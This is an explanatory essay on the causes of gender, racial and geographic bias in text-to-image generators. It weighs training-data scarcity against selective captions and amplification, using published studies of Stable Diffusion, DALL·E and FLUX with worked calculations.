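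An error of that size would hardly affect the result for engineers. Even if the classifier mistook 40% of the women for men, the true share of women among the engineers would be only 5% to 7%.

Image generators differ in which gender they favour for the same occupation. Five of the six models that Vandewiele and colleagues tested drew men in at least 92% of their surgeon images, but FLUX.1-dev drew women in 77%. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that engineers were 77.75% male on average. For chief executives, pilots and scientists, three of the four models it tested drew mostly men, while DALL·E 3 favoured women. DALL·E 3 rewrites its prompts, so its result is weak evidence of how many women were in its training pictures.

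Picture quality also depends more on the role than on the gender. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared pictures generated from prompts such as "a female announcer" with image-search results for the same words. With some exceptions, the generated pictures matched the search results more closely for the gender that dominated the job. DALL·E 2, for example, did better on male roofers than female roofers, and on female nurses than male nurses.

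For announcers, the FID (lower is better) was 164 with "male" in the prompt and 237 with "female". The female announcers varied little, and most looked East Asian. A shortage of training pictures could explain this, but only if pictures of female announcers in particular were scarce, since DALL·E 2 did not draw women badly in general. OpenAI's changes to make the people in DALL·E 2's images more varied may also have influenced who appeared.

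Overall scarcity is a more plausible explanation for racial bias, but it is insufficient there too. Black people are roughly 7% of everyone pictured in LAION-400M. If Stable Diffusion generated Black people at that rate, a set of 50 pictures would contain none about 3% of the time, since 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03. Naik and Nushi had annotators label 50 Stable Diffusion pictures for each of more than 40 occupations, and for 37% of the occupations, no Black people appeared. Yet the model generated far more Black childcare workers than US employment figures would suggest. Stable Diffusion was trained on a larger and differently filtered dataset, so the 7% is only a rough guide, but the share of Black people clearly depended on the job.

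### A shortage of female engineers is still a shortage

Defenders of the scarcity explanation can reasonably reply that the 45% figure is irrelevant, because their explanation doesn't require women to be rare everywhere. They argue that the training data contain too few female engineers and that the skew would shrink if developers added enough of them.

The reply is correct, but it gives up the contrast between scarcity and association. For any role,

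women per man in the role = women per man overall × (role's frequency among women / role's frequency among men)

The last factor is association bias, written as a ratio instead of a difference. Once the overall numbers are fixed, saying that few engineers are women is the same as saying that engineers are rarer among women than among men. Scarcity within a role and association bias describe the same fact, so no experiment can show that one of them is the real cause.

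The LAION figures show how much each factor contributes. Women are 45% of people overall, or 0.82 women per man, and 25% of engineers, or 0.33 women per man. The association factor is therefore 0.33 / 0.82, or about 0.41. Among captions that leave gender out, the ratio falls to 0.11, so selective captions contribute another factor of about 0.33:

0.82 × 0.41 × 0.33 ≈ 0.11 women per man, or 10% women

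Setting one factor at a time to 1 gives the effect of removing that cause alone.

| Cause removed | Women drawn for "an engineer" |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Overall shortage of women | 12% |
| Link between gender and engineering | 21% |
| Difference in how often captions mention gender | 25% |

The sum is approximate because the overall share comes from LAION-400M, the figures for engineers come from a sample of its larger successor, and the calculation assumes that the generator adds no bias of its own. But the overall shortage would have to be much larger to matter as much as the other two causes. For engineers, the captions matter slightly more than the pictures.

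### What is left to disagree about

One remaining dispute is whether the problem is the ratio of women to men in the training data or the number of women. If the data contains 250 images of female engineers and 750 of male engineers, a developer could fix the ratio by deleting 500 images of men. But if the generator was trained on too few images of female engineers to draw them well, the women's faces it produces would stay as poor or as repetitive as before.

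A model may also associate engineers with men because of pictures that don't show engineers. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots. Even if a dataset showed equal numbers of male and female pilots, a model might still associate the job with men, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. Hard hats and tools could create the same indirect link for engineers. Counting pictures of female engineers would not reveal this link, and adding more might not remove it. Girrbach and colleagues counted only direct pairings of words and gender in LAION-400M and left indirect ones to future work.

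Counting the women in a dataset doesn't show how they are depicted. Half the engineers could be women, all of them smiling at the camera with a clipboard while the men repair turbines. A generator trained on those pictures would pass any test that only counts women and men, and adding another 10,000 pictures of the same kind would not correct the stereotype.

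## How far the training data account for generated gender ratios

Stable Diffusion and its LAION training data were both public, so outside researchers could compare the model's pictures with those it was trained on. Seshadri and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. At first the model seemed to exaggerate the gender skew in its data considerably, but most of the excess disappeared when they counted only training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts.

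Other studies use the word "amplification" for a gap between generated pictures and employment statistics. Gupta and Brown report that the share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures was on average 27.1 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. That gap includes any skew already in the training pictures. Women are 48% of scientists in the employment figures but 33.4% in the LAION pictures that Seshadri and colleagues sampled for the same word, so about 15 points of the shortfall for scientists were already in the training pictures.

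### Sixty-two occupations and four prompts

Seshadri and colleagues searched LAION's captions for 62 occupations, from "accountant" to "writer", and took a random sample of 500 pictures for each. They then gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 four prompts per occupation: "A photo of the face of [occupation]", "A portrait photo of [occupation]", "A photo of [occupation] smiling" and "A photo of [occupation] at work". They generated 500 pictures per prompt for each occupation, or 124,000 with each version of the model.

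They used a face detector to keep only pictures with a single face in both sets, then used CLIP to label perceived gender by whether each picture was closer to "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man". They discarded any picture if CLIP's confidence was below 90%. Seven people also labelled 200 of the pictures, and CLIP's label matched the majority's 98% of the time.

The measure of amplification for one occupation is

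A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Here G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. The result is positive if the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures are. For engineers, women were 20.6% of the training sample and 2.6% of the pictures that version 1.4 drew for the first prompt:

A = |2.6 − 50| − |20.6 − 50| = 47.4 − 29.4 = 18.0 percentage points

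Selective captions explain the gender ratios less fully than the round figures in the paper's introduction suggest. Those figures put women at 25% of engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones. In the full results, version 1.4 generated between 0% and 2.6% women, depending on the prompt, and version 1.5 came close to 10% for only one of the four prompts.

### How the measured amplification shrinks

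In the first comparison, amplification for version 1.4 averaged 12.57 percentage points across occupations and prompts. Seshadri and colleagues then compared the same generated images with different training pictures. The table gives the amplification in percentage points.

| Training pictures counted | Face | Portrait | Smiling | At work | Average, version 1.4 | Average, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
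| All whose captions name the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions that don't mention gender | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The second row excludes captions that contain a gendered word, a pronoun or a recognisably male or female first name. On average, 59.5% of the captions contained at least one of these.

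Removing captions that indicate gender matters because captions tend to name the gender that is unusual for the job. For mechanics, captions indicated gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men. Across all 62 occupations, captions tended to indicate women's gender more often when the training pictures included fewer women (correlation −0.458).

Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample. The two mention rates imply that women were about 8.9% of the mechanics whose captions leave gender out, but only 1.6% of the mechanics that version 1.4 generated for the first prompt were women. Selective captions therefore account for about 9 of the 16 points of amplification and leave about 7 unexplained.

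For the third row, the team used a separate language model to measure how close each caption was in meaning to the prompt, and kept the closest 500 for each occupation. They avoided CLIP because Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from it, so using CLIP could have carried the encoder's bias into the selection.

The word "president" shows why the captions used for comparison should be similar to the prompt. In the random sample, captions containing the word referred to people such as the presidents of a business association, a cricket board and a basketball team's operations. Stable Diffusion generated images of heads of state, often American ones. The captions most similar to the prompt also mainly described heads of state, such as "Official Portrait of President Ronald Reagan". The first comparison had therefore wrongly counted the difference between company presidents and US presidents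 as bias exaggerated by the generator.

Combining the two restrictions reduced the average to 4.35 points, about a third of the original figure.

### Captions used as prompts

Seshadri and colleagues then removed the difference between captions and prompts by using the sampled captions as prompts. They generated ten pictures from each caption and compared these with the original training pictures. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points.

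Much of this agreement is unsurprising. When a caption indicated gender, the generated person matched the gender in the training picture 98.41% of the time, which shows only that the model follows instructions. Captions that didn't mention gender are a better test, and for those the amplification was 2.05 points.

The model might have memorised its training pictures and reproduced them when prompted with their captions. To test this, the team had a language model paraphrase the captions and repeated the experiment with the paraphrases. Amplification was 0.69 points for all the paraphrases and 2.49 for those that did not mention gender, so the result does not depend on the captions' exact wording.

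This is strong evidence that Stable Diffusion reproduces the gender ratios of its training data when the prompts are as detailed and varied as the captions. Guidance and the rest of the generator could still shift the ratios when the prompt is short. For example, if 30 out of 100 captions about lawyers contain cues, such as a dress, that make the model draw a woman 90% of the time, and the other 70 produce a woman 5% of the time, then 30.5% of the images will show women. If guidance made every caption produce only its likelier gender, that share would fall only to 30%. But a bare prompt for "a lawyer" combines all those possibilities, and pushing it towards the likelier gender could remove nearly all the women.

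Seshadri and colleagues used the default guidance setting throughout, so their experiments can't separate the effect of guidance from that of a mismatch between captions and prompts. They describe the result from identical captions as a lower bound on amplification and acknowledge that people rarely write prompts like those captions.

Some later papers cite only the initial result. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) lists the study by Seshadri and colleagues as evidence that training amplifies biases beyond their level in the data, although they had attributed most of the apparent amplification to how researchers measured it.

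### The portrait prompt

The remaining amplification varies widely between prompts. After both restrictions, average amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for "portrait" and "at work".

The prompt "A portrait photo of" had the largest remainder, 8.72 points. Women made up 9.4% of the attorneys it generated, compared with 42.8% for "A photo of the face of" and 65.1% for "at work". The training pictures of attorneys were the same in each case, so the share of women in them cannot by itself predict all three results.

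Across the paper's 62 occupations, women made up an average of 45.1% of the people in the training pictures and 44.7% of those that version 1.4 drew for the "face" prompt, but only 29.2% for the portrait prompt. The face prompt increased the gender imbalance in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, but hardly changed the overall average. The portrait prompt also shifted the overall average towards men.

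The amplification formula does not distinguish between these effects. A general shift towards men counts as amplification in male-dominated jobs and as a reduction in female-dominated ones. The two would partly cancel in the average, but Seshadri and colleagues excluded any occupation whose majority gender changed. With the portrait prompt, this removed 11 of the 23 occupations with a female majority in the training data, because they became mostly male in the generated images. Pharmacists, for example, went from 68% women to 26.9%.

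Roos and colleagues used the same portrait wording for lawyers but did not estimate a baseline from LAION, because its captions differ too much from such a prompt.

### Occupations that changed sides

The exclusions also remove some of the largest differences between the training data and the generated images. For the face prompt and version 1.4, the majority gender changed in 14 of the 62 occupations. Women were 30.2% of the surgeons in the training sample and 82.5% of those generated, while their share of supervisors fell from 65.2% to 18.3%. On average, the share of women changed by about 30 percentage points in the 14 excluded occupations and by about 12 in the 48 that remained.

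Including the excluded occupations would raise the average amplification for this prompt only from 10.24 to 10.8 points. The formula compares only distances from an even split, so the surgeons' change of 52 points would count as 12.7. But in the first comparison, the training data predict the output worst for the excluded occupations. Seshadri and colleagues write that more research is needed to explain these cases.

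Changing the training pictures can also change which occupations are excluded, because an occupation may fall on the other side of 50% in a new sample. The rows of the table may therefore be averages over different sets of occupations.

Seshadri and colleagues name the CLIP text encoder as a possible source of the remaining amplification, but they could not test this because CLIP's training data are not public. CLIP also assigned the gender labels. These agreed well with human labels, so large errors are unlikely, but an error of a point or two could remain and would matter because the remaining amplification is only 2.05 points. The labels were only male and female, so the study cannot show whether the model reproduces the share of non-binary people in its data.

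### Matching pictures instead of captions

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) found amplification in most occupations in an earlier comparison, *Fair Diffusion*. They selected training pictures by appearance instead of caption, using CLIP to compare the pictures in LAION's English subset with "A photo of the face of a" followed by each of about 150 occupations, and kept the 1.83 million that scored above 0.27. They then generated 250 pictures per occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and labelled both sets with a gender classifier trained on FairFace.

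The generated pictures were more skewed than the training pictures in 56% of the occupations, less skewed in 22%, and equally skewed, to within 4 points, in the other 22%. With only 250 generated pictures, a share of 25% has a margin of error of about 5.4 points, so some occupations could be in the wrong category by chance. But chance alone would not make increases more than twice as common as reductions.

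Seshadri and colleagues' results are fairly comparable, because they used the same version of the model and almost the same prompt. Their first comparison uses every caption that names the occupation. Under the 4-point rule, the generated images in that comparison would count as more skewed than the training pictures for 42 of the 62 occupations (68%), about the same for 11 and less skewed for 9. The two studies therefore broadly agree until Seshadri and colleagues restrict the captions.

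Friedrich and colleagues' method could bias the comparison in either direction. If CLIP associates firefighting with men, it will give pictures of female firefighters lower scores, and some will fall below the cut-off. The training pictures would then look more male than they are, which would hide amplification. Friedrich and colleagues chose a low cut-off to reduce this problem.

Selecting pictures by appearance, however, ignores their captions. It counts a picture captioned "female firefighter" together with those whose captions don't mention gender, so the amplification could look larger than it is if captions mention gender selectively. The study therefore does not contradict the later finding that most of the excess comes from a mismatch between captions and prompts.

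Friedrich and colleagues caution that the excess could come from the training data, the training method or CLIP. They found that CLIP places pictures of men closer to pictures of engineering and pictures of women closer to pictures of caregiving. But that test used CLIP's image encoder, and Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder.

### Thousands of words for people

Girrbach and colleagues compared far more categories, using the gender labels they had made for LAION-400M. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two published lists. For each word, they found every caption that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They excluded words with fewer than 100 appearances as too rare to give a reliable share, which left 2,261 words from the list that Guilbeault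 and colleagues had used for Google Images and 356 from the other.

To compare generated images with the training data, the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a" followed by each word. They aimed for 100 usable pictures per word, each showing one person whose gender a vision-language model could label, but stopped after 500 attempts even if they had fewer.

They also tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M. CLIP does not generate images, so they measured whether its representation of each word was closer on average to images of women or of men. They repeated this with three sets of images, because the result depends on which women and men are pictured.

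They then fitted a straight line to predict each model's bias from the bias in the data:

predicted model bias = a + b × data bias

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors / sum of squared deviations from the average)

R² is 1 if every word lies exactly on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average.

| Model | Pictures used to test it | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Its own output | 0.64 |
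| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Its own output | 0.63 |
| CLIP | CausalFaces, artificial faces | 0.57 |
| CLIP | Phase, photographs of people | 0.64 |
| CLIP | LAION-400M | 0.71 |

The fit was weaker for words from the second list, which includes more general terms, such as adjectives, that often appear in captions unrelated to people. It was also weak for CLIP's associations with 59 crime-related words and 42 personality traits. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words. Nearly all the crime words are also more strongly associated with men, so there is little variation for a linear fit to explain.

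### What a good fit can hide

Girrbach and colleagues summarise the result as a linear fit that predicts 60–70% of gender bias. In the published abstract, they write that the data "explain" that share, which suggests a stronger causal link than the evidence supports. In both versions, the percentage refers to variation between words. It does not mean that 60–70% of the skew in any given set of pictures comes from the data, or that the generator added the rest.

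A good fit is compatible with strong amplification. The table shows three invented generators that draw people for three occupations.

| Women in the training pictures | Copies the data | Draws 20 points fewer women | Doubles the distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 90% |

All three have an R² of 1 because a straight line predicts their output perfectly. R² does not measure a shift towards men, which changes the line's height (a), or amplification, which changes its slope (b).

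Seshadri and colleagues' figures show that this can happen with a real generator. For version 1.4 and the face prompt, a straight line fitted to all 62 occupations has an R² of about 0.66, slightly higher than that of Girrbach and colleagues' fit for the same model. The line's slope is about 1.25, so a 10-point difference between two occupations in the training data becomes a difference of about 12.5 points in the output. The same pictures gave an average amplification of 10.24 points.

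Girrbach and colleagues think the true relationship between gender ratios in the training data and in Stable Diffusion's output is S-shaped, with moderate skews in the data becoming extreme in the output. They also found that many words that appear mostly with women in the data produced mostly images of men. Fitting a curve rather than a straight line raised R² by only one to three points, so they doubt that a better curve would account for the generated ratios and suggest looking at indirect associations instead.

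Captions that mention gender selectively could also produce an S-shape. Girrbach and colleagues counted all captions that contained a given word, including those that mentioned gender. If captions mention gender more often for female mechanics and male nurses, both jobs will look more balanced in these counts than they are among gender-neutral captions, which resemble a neutral prompt. A generator that matched the gender-neutral captions would then appear to exaggerate the data. Repeating the analysis with only those captions would test this, and the labels needed to do so already exist.

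### The wrong part of LAION

The fit for Stable Diffusion is further complicated because the models were trained on other parts of LAION, although one summary in the paper describes their training data as LAION-400M or similar. CompVis reports that version 1.1 was trained on the English part of LAION-5B and then on a subset of 170 million high-resolution pictures. According to CompVis's table of versions, version 1.2 and later versions were trained for at least another 515,000 steps on pictures that had passed the attractiveness filter.

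Girrbach and colleagues expected the collections to contain similar mixtures of people and concepts. Random differences between them would usually weaken the fit, so the true training data would predict the output better than LAION-400M does. But systematic differences could be mistaken for bias in the generator. Suppose the attractiveness filter removed a larger share of the pictures of male engineers than of female engineers. The model would then generate more women than LAION-400M predicts, even if it exactly reproduced the gender ratio in its real training data.

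The nearly identical results for versions 1.1 and 1.4 suggest that the filter did not greatly alter which words lean towards men or women. They do not rule out an equal shift across all the words, which would leave R² unchanged.

The mismatch also shows why prediction does not prove cause. Gender ratios in LAION-400M predict the output of models trained on other collections, presumably because the collections all come from the same web and probably share many pictures. OpenAI also trained CLIP on data from the web, so even if Stable Diffusion had learned all its gender associations through CLIP's text encoder and none from LAION, the ratios in LAION-400M might still predict its output fairly well. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the data and retrain the model, as OpenAI did when it tested the filters for DALL·E 2's training data.

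The CLIP results avoid part of this problem because those models were trained on LAION-400M and did not use an encoder taken from another model. They are better evidence that a model learns associations from its own training data, but CLIP matches images with text and does not generate images.

### Race

None of these comparisons shows how far the training data account for racial skew in generated images. Seshadri et al. and Friedrich et al. compared training data with output only for gender. Girrbach et al. tried to do the same for race, but their results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who are not white.

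Black people are about 7% of everyone pictured in LAION-400M, so a word that appears with 100 people, around the minimum for the gender analysis, would appear with about seven Black people. The margin of error on that share is about 5 percentage points either way, which makes it hard to tell whether a word appears with Black people at the usual rate or at twice that rate. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people are rarer still, so the word would often appear with only one or two people from each group, or none.

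Girrbach and colleagues recommend studying race through controlled experiments with rebalanced data. These could provide enough pictures of each group in each role to measure the association. LAION-400M has too few for most of the words they tested.

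## What happens when the prompt names the group

A prompt such as "a Nigerian woman" specifies who should appear in the picture. How often the group appears is then no longer in question, so any remaining fault is better evidence of how the generator has learned to draw the group. Such prompts also let researchers generate thousands of pictures of a group that is rare in the training data, which avoids part of the difficulty that hindered the comparisons for race.

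When a prompt names a gender, generators usually depict it. Stable Diffusion's images had a 98.41% match with gendered captions. But a named group can still fail to appear as requested, look wrong, look the same in every picture, or be shown with stereotyped clothes and surroundings.

Naming the group does not solve the problem of selective captions. A generator learns what "a kitchen in Nigeria" looks like mainly from images whose captions mention Nigeria, and people mention the country only when they think it is worth mentioning. The generator learns little about Nigeria from a photo of an ordinary kitchen in Lagos captioned "modern kitchen". In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find locations in English captions for 20 common subjects. In the cleaned version of LAION, 55.1% of the captions gave no location. The figure was 66.8% for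 cars and 83.0% for kitchens.

### Prompts written against the stereotype

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw 100 faces for each of ten descriptions. The faces for "a poor person" had dark skin, so the team tried to contradict the stereotype in the prompt. For "a white poor person", most of the faces still had dark skin, some with blue eyes. For "a photo of an African man and his mansion", the model drew a simple or broken-down house. When the team described the man as wealthy, he wore a suit, but the house was still simple or broken-down.

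The paper mainly presents randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how often these prompts fail. But a general shortage of white people cannot explain the "white poor person" result, because they are the largest racial group in LAION-400M. The cause may be that captions about poverty mostly accompany images of dark-skinned people. Captions for images of poor white people may also leave out the word "white", as Wolfe and Caliskan's tests of CLIP would suggest. Or the text encoder may combine "white" and "poor" badly.

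Bianchi and colleagues point out that a Google search for "African man and his mansion" did find a richly dressed African man in front of an ornate house. Such pictures therefore exist on the web, but a generator probably needs many of them to learn from, and a search can succeed if there is only one.

They also tested DALL·E, which OpenAI had already adjusted to show more varied people. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person seemed to be listening to someone else lead. The problem disappeared when "blonde" replaced "disabled", so DALL·E could draw a woman leading a meeting. This is a single scene, and the team looked only at the first page of results. Kolli and colleagues cite later research in which medical and workplace settings substantially changed how generators portrayed disability.

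A larger test combined nationality with a job. In *OASIS Uncovers*, Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) used each of three open models to generate 2,000 pictures of people of each nationality, and then added the word "doctor" to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of men.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian person | 78.5% | 78.1% | 31.6% |
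| Doctor | 93% | 78% | 93% |
| Indian doctor | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Iranian person | 98% | 99.8% | 83.6% |
| Iranian doctor | 98% | 100% | 100% |

FLUX.1 drew women in about two thirds of its pictures of Indian people but in none of its pictures of Indian doctors. It had clearly learned to draw Indian women, so an overall shortage of them cannot explain their absence. Nor do the separate effects of the two words. If nationality and job influenced gender independently, and "a person" came out male half the time, the odds for FLUX.1 would multiply:

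(31.6 / 68.4) × (93 / 7) ≈ 6.1 men per woman, or 86% men

Combining "Indian" and "doctor" in the prompt removes the remaining women from the images. The training pictures may include too few female Indian doctors, or guidance may exaggerate a milder skew. CLIP assigned the labels, and it may also be biased towards labelling people in doctors' coats as men.

### How residents rated pictures of their own countries

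If a generator had too few pictures of a place to learn from, its pictures of that place should look wrong even when the prompt names it. Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, tested this with 540 people in 27 countries. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures of ten ordinary things, such as houses, roads and weddings, matched their own surroundings. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion made half the pictures from prompts that named no country and half from prompts for a "typical" example in the participant's country.

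| Residents of | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 |

Ratings rose in every country when the prompt named the country. Both systems had therefore learned something about Greek and Japanese houses, but they seldom drew them without that cue. The training data probably included enough of these houses to learn from, but as a small share of the total.

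The remaining shortfall does not follow national wealth. Once the prompt named the country, New Zealand had the lowest score, well behind India and Mexico. But South Africa was the only African country in the study, and each country's score for one system and one kind of prompt is based on just 20 pictures. The word "typical" may also have encouraged clichés.

In *DIG In*, Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) compared generated objects with residents' own photographs rather than asking residents for ratings. The photographs came from GeoDE, which covers six world regions, and the team used 27 objects with 180 pictures of each per region. They measured realism as the share of generated pictures that closely resembled a real photograph, and variety as the share of real photographs for which there was a similar generated picture.

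When the prompt named only the object, the scores were similar for all regions. When it also named the region, Africa, East Asia and West Asia tended to score lower on both measures than Europe and the Americas. Almost all the cars generated for Africa were boxy off-road vehicles in rural or desert scenery. One system drew West Asian stoves as round basins of burning coal. Such cars and stoves were rare in the residents' photographs.

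A sharp picture of a coal basin gets a low realism score in this test if few residents own one. The result is therefore stronger evidence of stereotyped content than of poor image quality, and the rankings of generated faces remain a better guide to whether generators draw rare groups less well. However, one paid version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 often left out the object and drew an outdoor scene instead. When prompts named a region, it did this most for Europe, which is hard to explain by a shortage of European pictures.

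### The same picture again and again

If scarcity causes low variety within a group, the problem should be worst for places with the fewest pictures.

Hall and colleagues found, however, that four of the five generators produced more varied pictures for most regions when the prompt named a country instead of a region. Cars for African countries, for example, included saloons as well as off-road vehicles. A shortage of training pictures alone should have had the opposite effect, because there are fewer pictures of any one country than of all Africa. Part of the gain came from pooling pictures from three countries per region, which adds variety by itself. But "Africa" may also be associated with a narrower set of pictures than a country's name is, since people in Nairobi presumably don't often use the word "Africa" when they caption pictures of their cars.

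Generated pictures also lack variety for places with plenty of real pictures. In their caption study, Basu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.3 to generate 250 pictures for each subject and country, and compared them with LAION pictures that had short captions. On average, the real pictures were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. The generated pictures looked moderately realistic but covered almost none of the real pictures' range on any continent.

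Guidance is a likely cause. The comparison also used one short prompt 250 times, while the real pictures had many different captions.

Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, measured variety with questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as what a house is made of or what kind of road is visible. They generated 160,000 pictures of ten subjects in 16 countries with four open models, and a vision-language model answered the questions for each picture. The score for one question is

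diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the pictures are spread across those answers. The score is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. If the pictures are split evenly between two of four possible answers, it is (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 0.33.

The generated objects averaged 0.44 for variety and their backgrounds 0.31, compared with 0.60 and 0.42 for GeoDE's photographs. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British ones were brick. When the team averaged the variety scores with similar ones for wealth and upkeep, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and India were among the least varied countries, while Egypt and Colombia were among the most varied. English captions mention the United States and the United Kingdom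 more than any other countries, so this is nearly the reverse of what would happen if scarcity reduced variety.

### Turbans, dirt roads and rose-gold laptops

The picture a generator keeps repeating is often a stereotype. Bianchi and colleagues found that an American man's car was shown as shiny and new, while the cars of Ethiopian and Iraqi men were shown as broken. *GeoDiv* confirms this pattern on a larger scale. 77% of its pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those for the United States had a paved one.

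The vision-language model also rated wealth and upkeep from 1 to 5. India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 for wealth, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Its ratings agreed fairly well with residents' ratings, but the team could not find enough participants in Nigeria to check the ratings there. Some of the gap reflects real differences in income. The gap was much smaller for FLUX.1, because it drew almost everything as polished and well kept, whatever the country. Its makers may have trained it on different pictures or tuned it towards attractive ones, but outsiders cannot tell which.

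Dehdashtian and colleagues tried to separate stereotypes from accurate differences by subtracting real-world rates:

stereotype score = the larger of 0 and (share in the pictures − share in reality)

An estimated 0.2% of Iranians wear a turban. Stable Diffusion 3 put one on 69% of the Iranians it drew, and FLUX.1 on 38.2%. The gap is too large for any plausible error in the estimate to explain.

Other baselines in the same paper are much worse. The paper sets the real share of Mexicans who wear a sombrero at 50%, apparently as a placeholder, so Stable Diffusion 3 gets a score of zero for sombreros even though it drew them on 17.6% of Mexicans. In their work on national stereotypes, Jha and colleagues (2024) instead compared how often an attribute appears with one nationality to how often it appears with people in general. This avoids guessing at real rates, but it also counts accurate differences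 as stereotypes.

Dehdashtian and colleagues also report that stereotypes are stronger for countries with fewer internet users, which would support the under-representation explanation. But they compared only India, Mexico and Iran, and used different attributes for each. In their published scores for FLUX.1, Mexico's average is slightly higher than Iran's (about 32 points against 31), although Mexico has more internet users.

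Image generators also apply stereotypes to objects when the prompt says who the objects are for. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, tested five generators, including the commercial systems GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro. They requested eight products, such as cars, sofas and laptops, for each of nine groups and with no group named, and generated 20 pictures per prompt. FLUX.2 Pro made every laptop for women rose gold. GPT Image-1 made brown teddy bears for Black people and printed "Black is Beautiful" on cups. In a later test by the team, Google's newer Nano Banana 2 also made rose-gold laptops for women.

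The paper's headline figure is that in 26.6% of combinations of object, model and group, all 20 pictures had the same attribute value. This makes the output sound more uniform than it was. The 26.6% corresponds to 852 cases, which implies a total of about 3,200:

5 generators × 8 products × 10 prompts × 8 attributes = 3,200

The figure therefore refers to single attributes, such as whether the background contains text, and the total seems to include prompts that named no group. A quarter of the attributes were constant, which is a weaker result than if a quarter of the picture sets had been uniform.

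Women are common in web pictures, so selective captions explain pink cars and rose-gold laptops better than scarcity does. Sellers use "for women" mainly for products they have coloured or shaped differently, and seldom for an ordinary laptop. Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro produced menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women", which Choi and colleagues call the most extreme bias in their study. That result may simply reflect which cups have "for women" in their descriptions. Other results look like confusion between racial terms and colours, as when Qwen-Image drew white cars for White people and black backpacks for Black people.

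Choi and colleagues also measured how much the products generated for each group differed from those generated when the prompt named no group, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference was smallest for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234), and largest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). This pattern resembles the markedness that Wolfe and Caliskan found in CLIP.

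Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts for cars and sofas reduced the differences between groups by 30.9% on average. But GPT Image-1 did this partly by drawing nearly the same car for everyone. Commercial systems may rewrite a prompt before generating the image, so these tests can't show which part of the system the stereotype came from.

The link between objects and gender also works in the other direction. When Girrbach and colleagues asked open models for "a person" in various places, women made up about 7% of the people in places connected with cars and 68% of those in schools and classrooms.

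Clothes and gender seem harder to change than scenery. When Kolli and colleagues put people with various jobs in unrelated scenes, the lighting and background changed most.

The paper also reports that visual features became more concentrated in unrelated scenes. Across all 92 jobs pooled together, concentration rose from 0.452 to 0.499 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average within individual jobs fell from 0.724 to 0.694. The pictures of different jobs became more alike, but the stereotype of each job did not become stronger.

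### Few photographs, or photographs from few sources

Under-representation can also produce stereotyped pictures, so a stereotyped picture doesn't rule it out as a cause. If a country appears in few training images, and most of those come from tourists and news photographers, a generator that copies them faithfully will draw wildlife, soldiers and dusty roads.

*Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) gives some support to this idea. The researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the names of 54 African countries and analysed the photographs that had map coordinates. South Africa had 128,294 such photographs and São Tomé and Príncipe had 776, the highest and lowest totals. European countries had more than African countries of similar population. Foreigners had taken most of the African photographs they analysed, while locals had taken most of the European ones. The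 researchers used the home location in each photographer's profile to tell locals from foreigners, so an emigrant visiting family would count as a foreigner.

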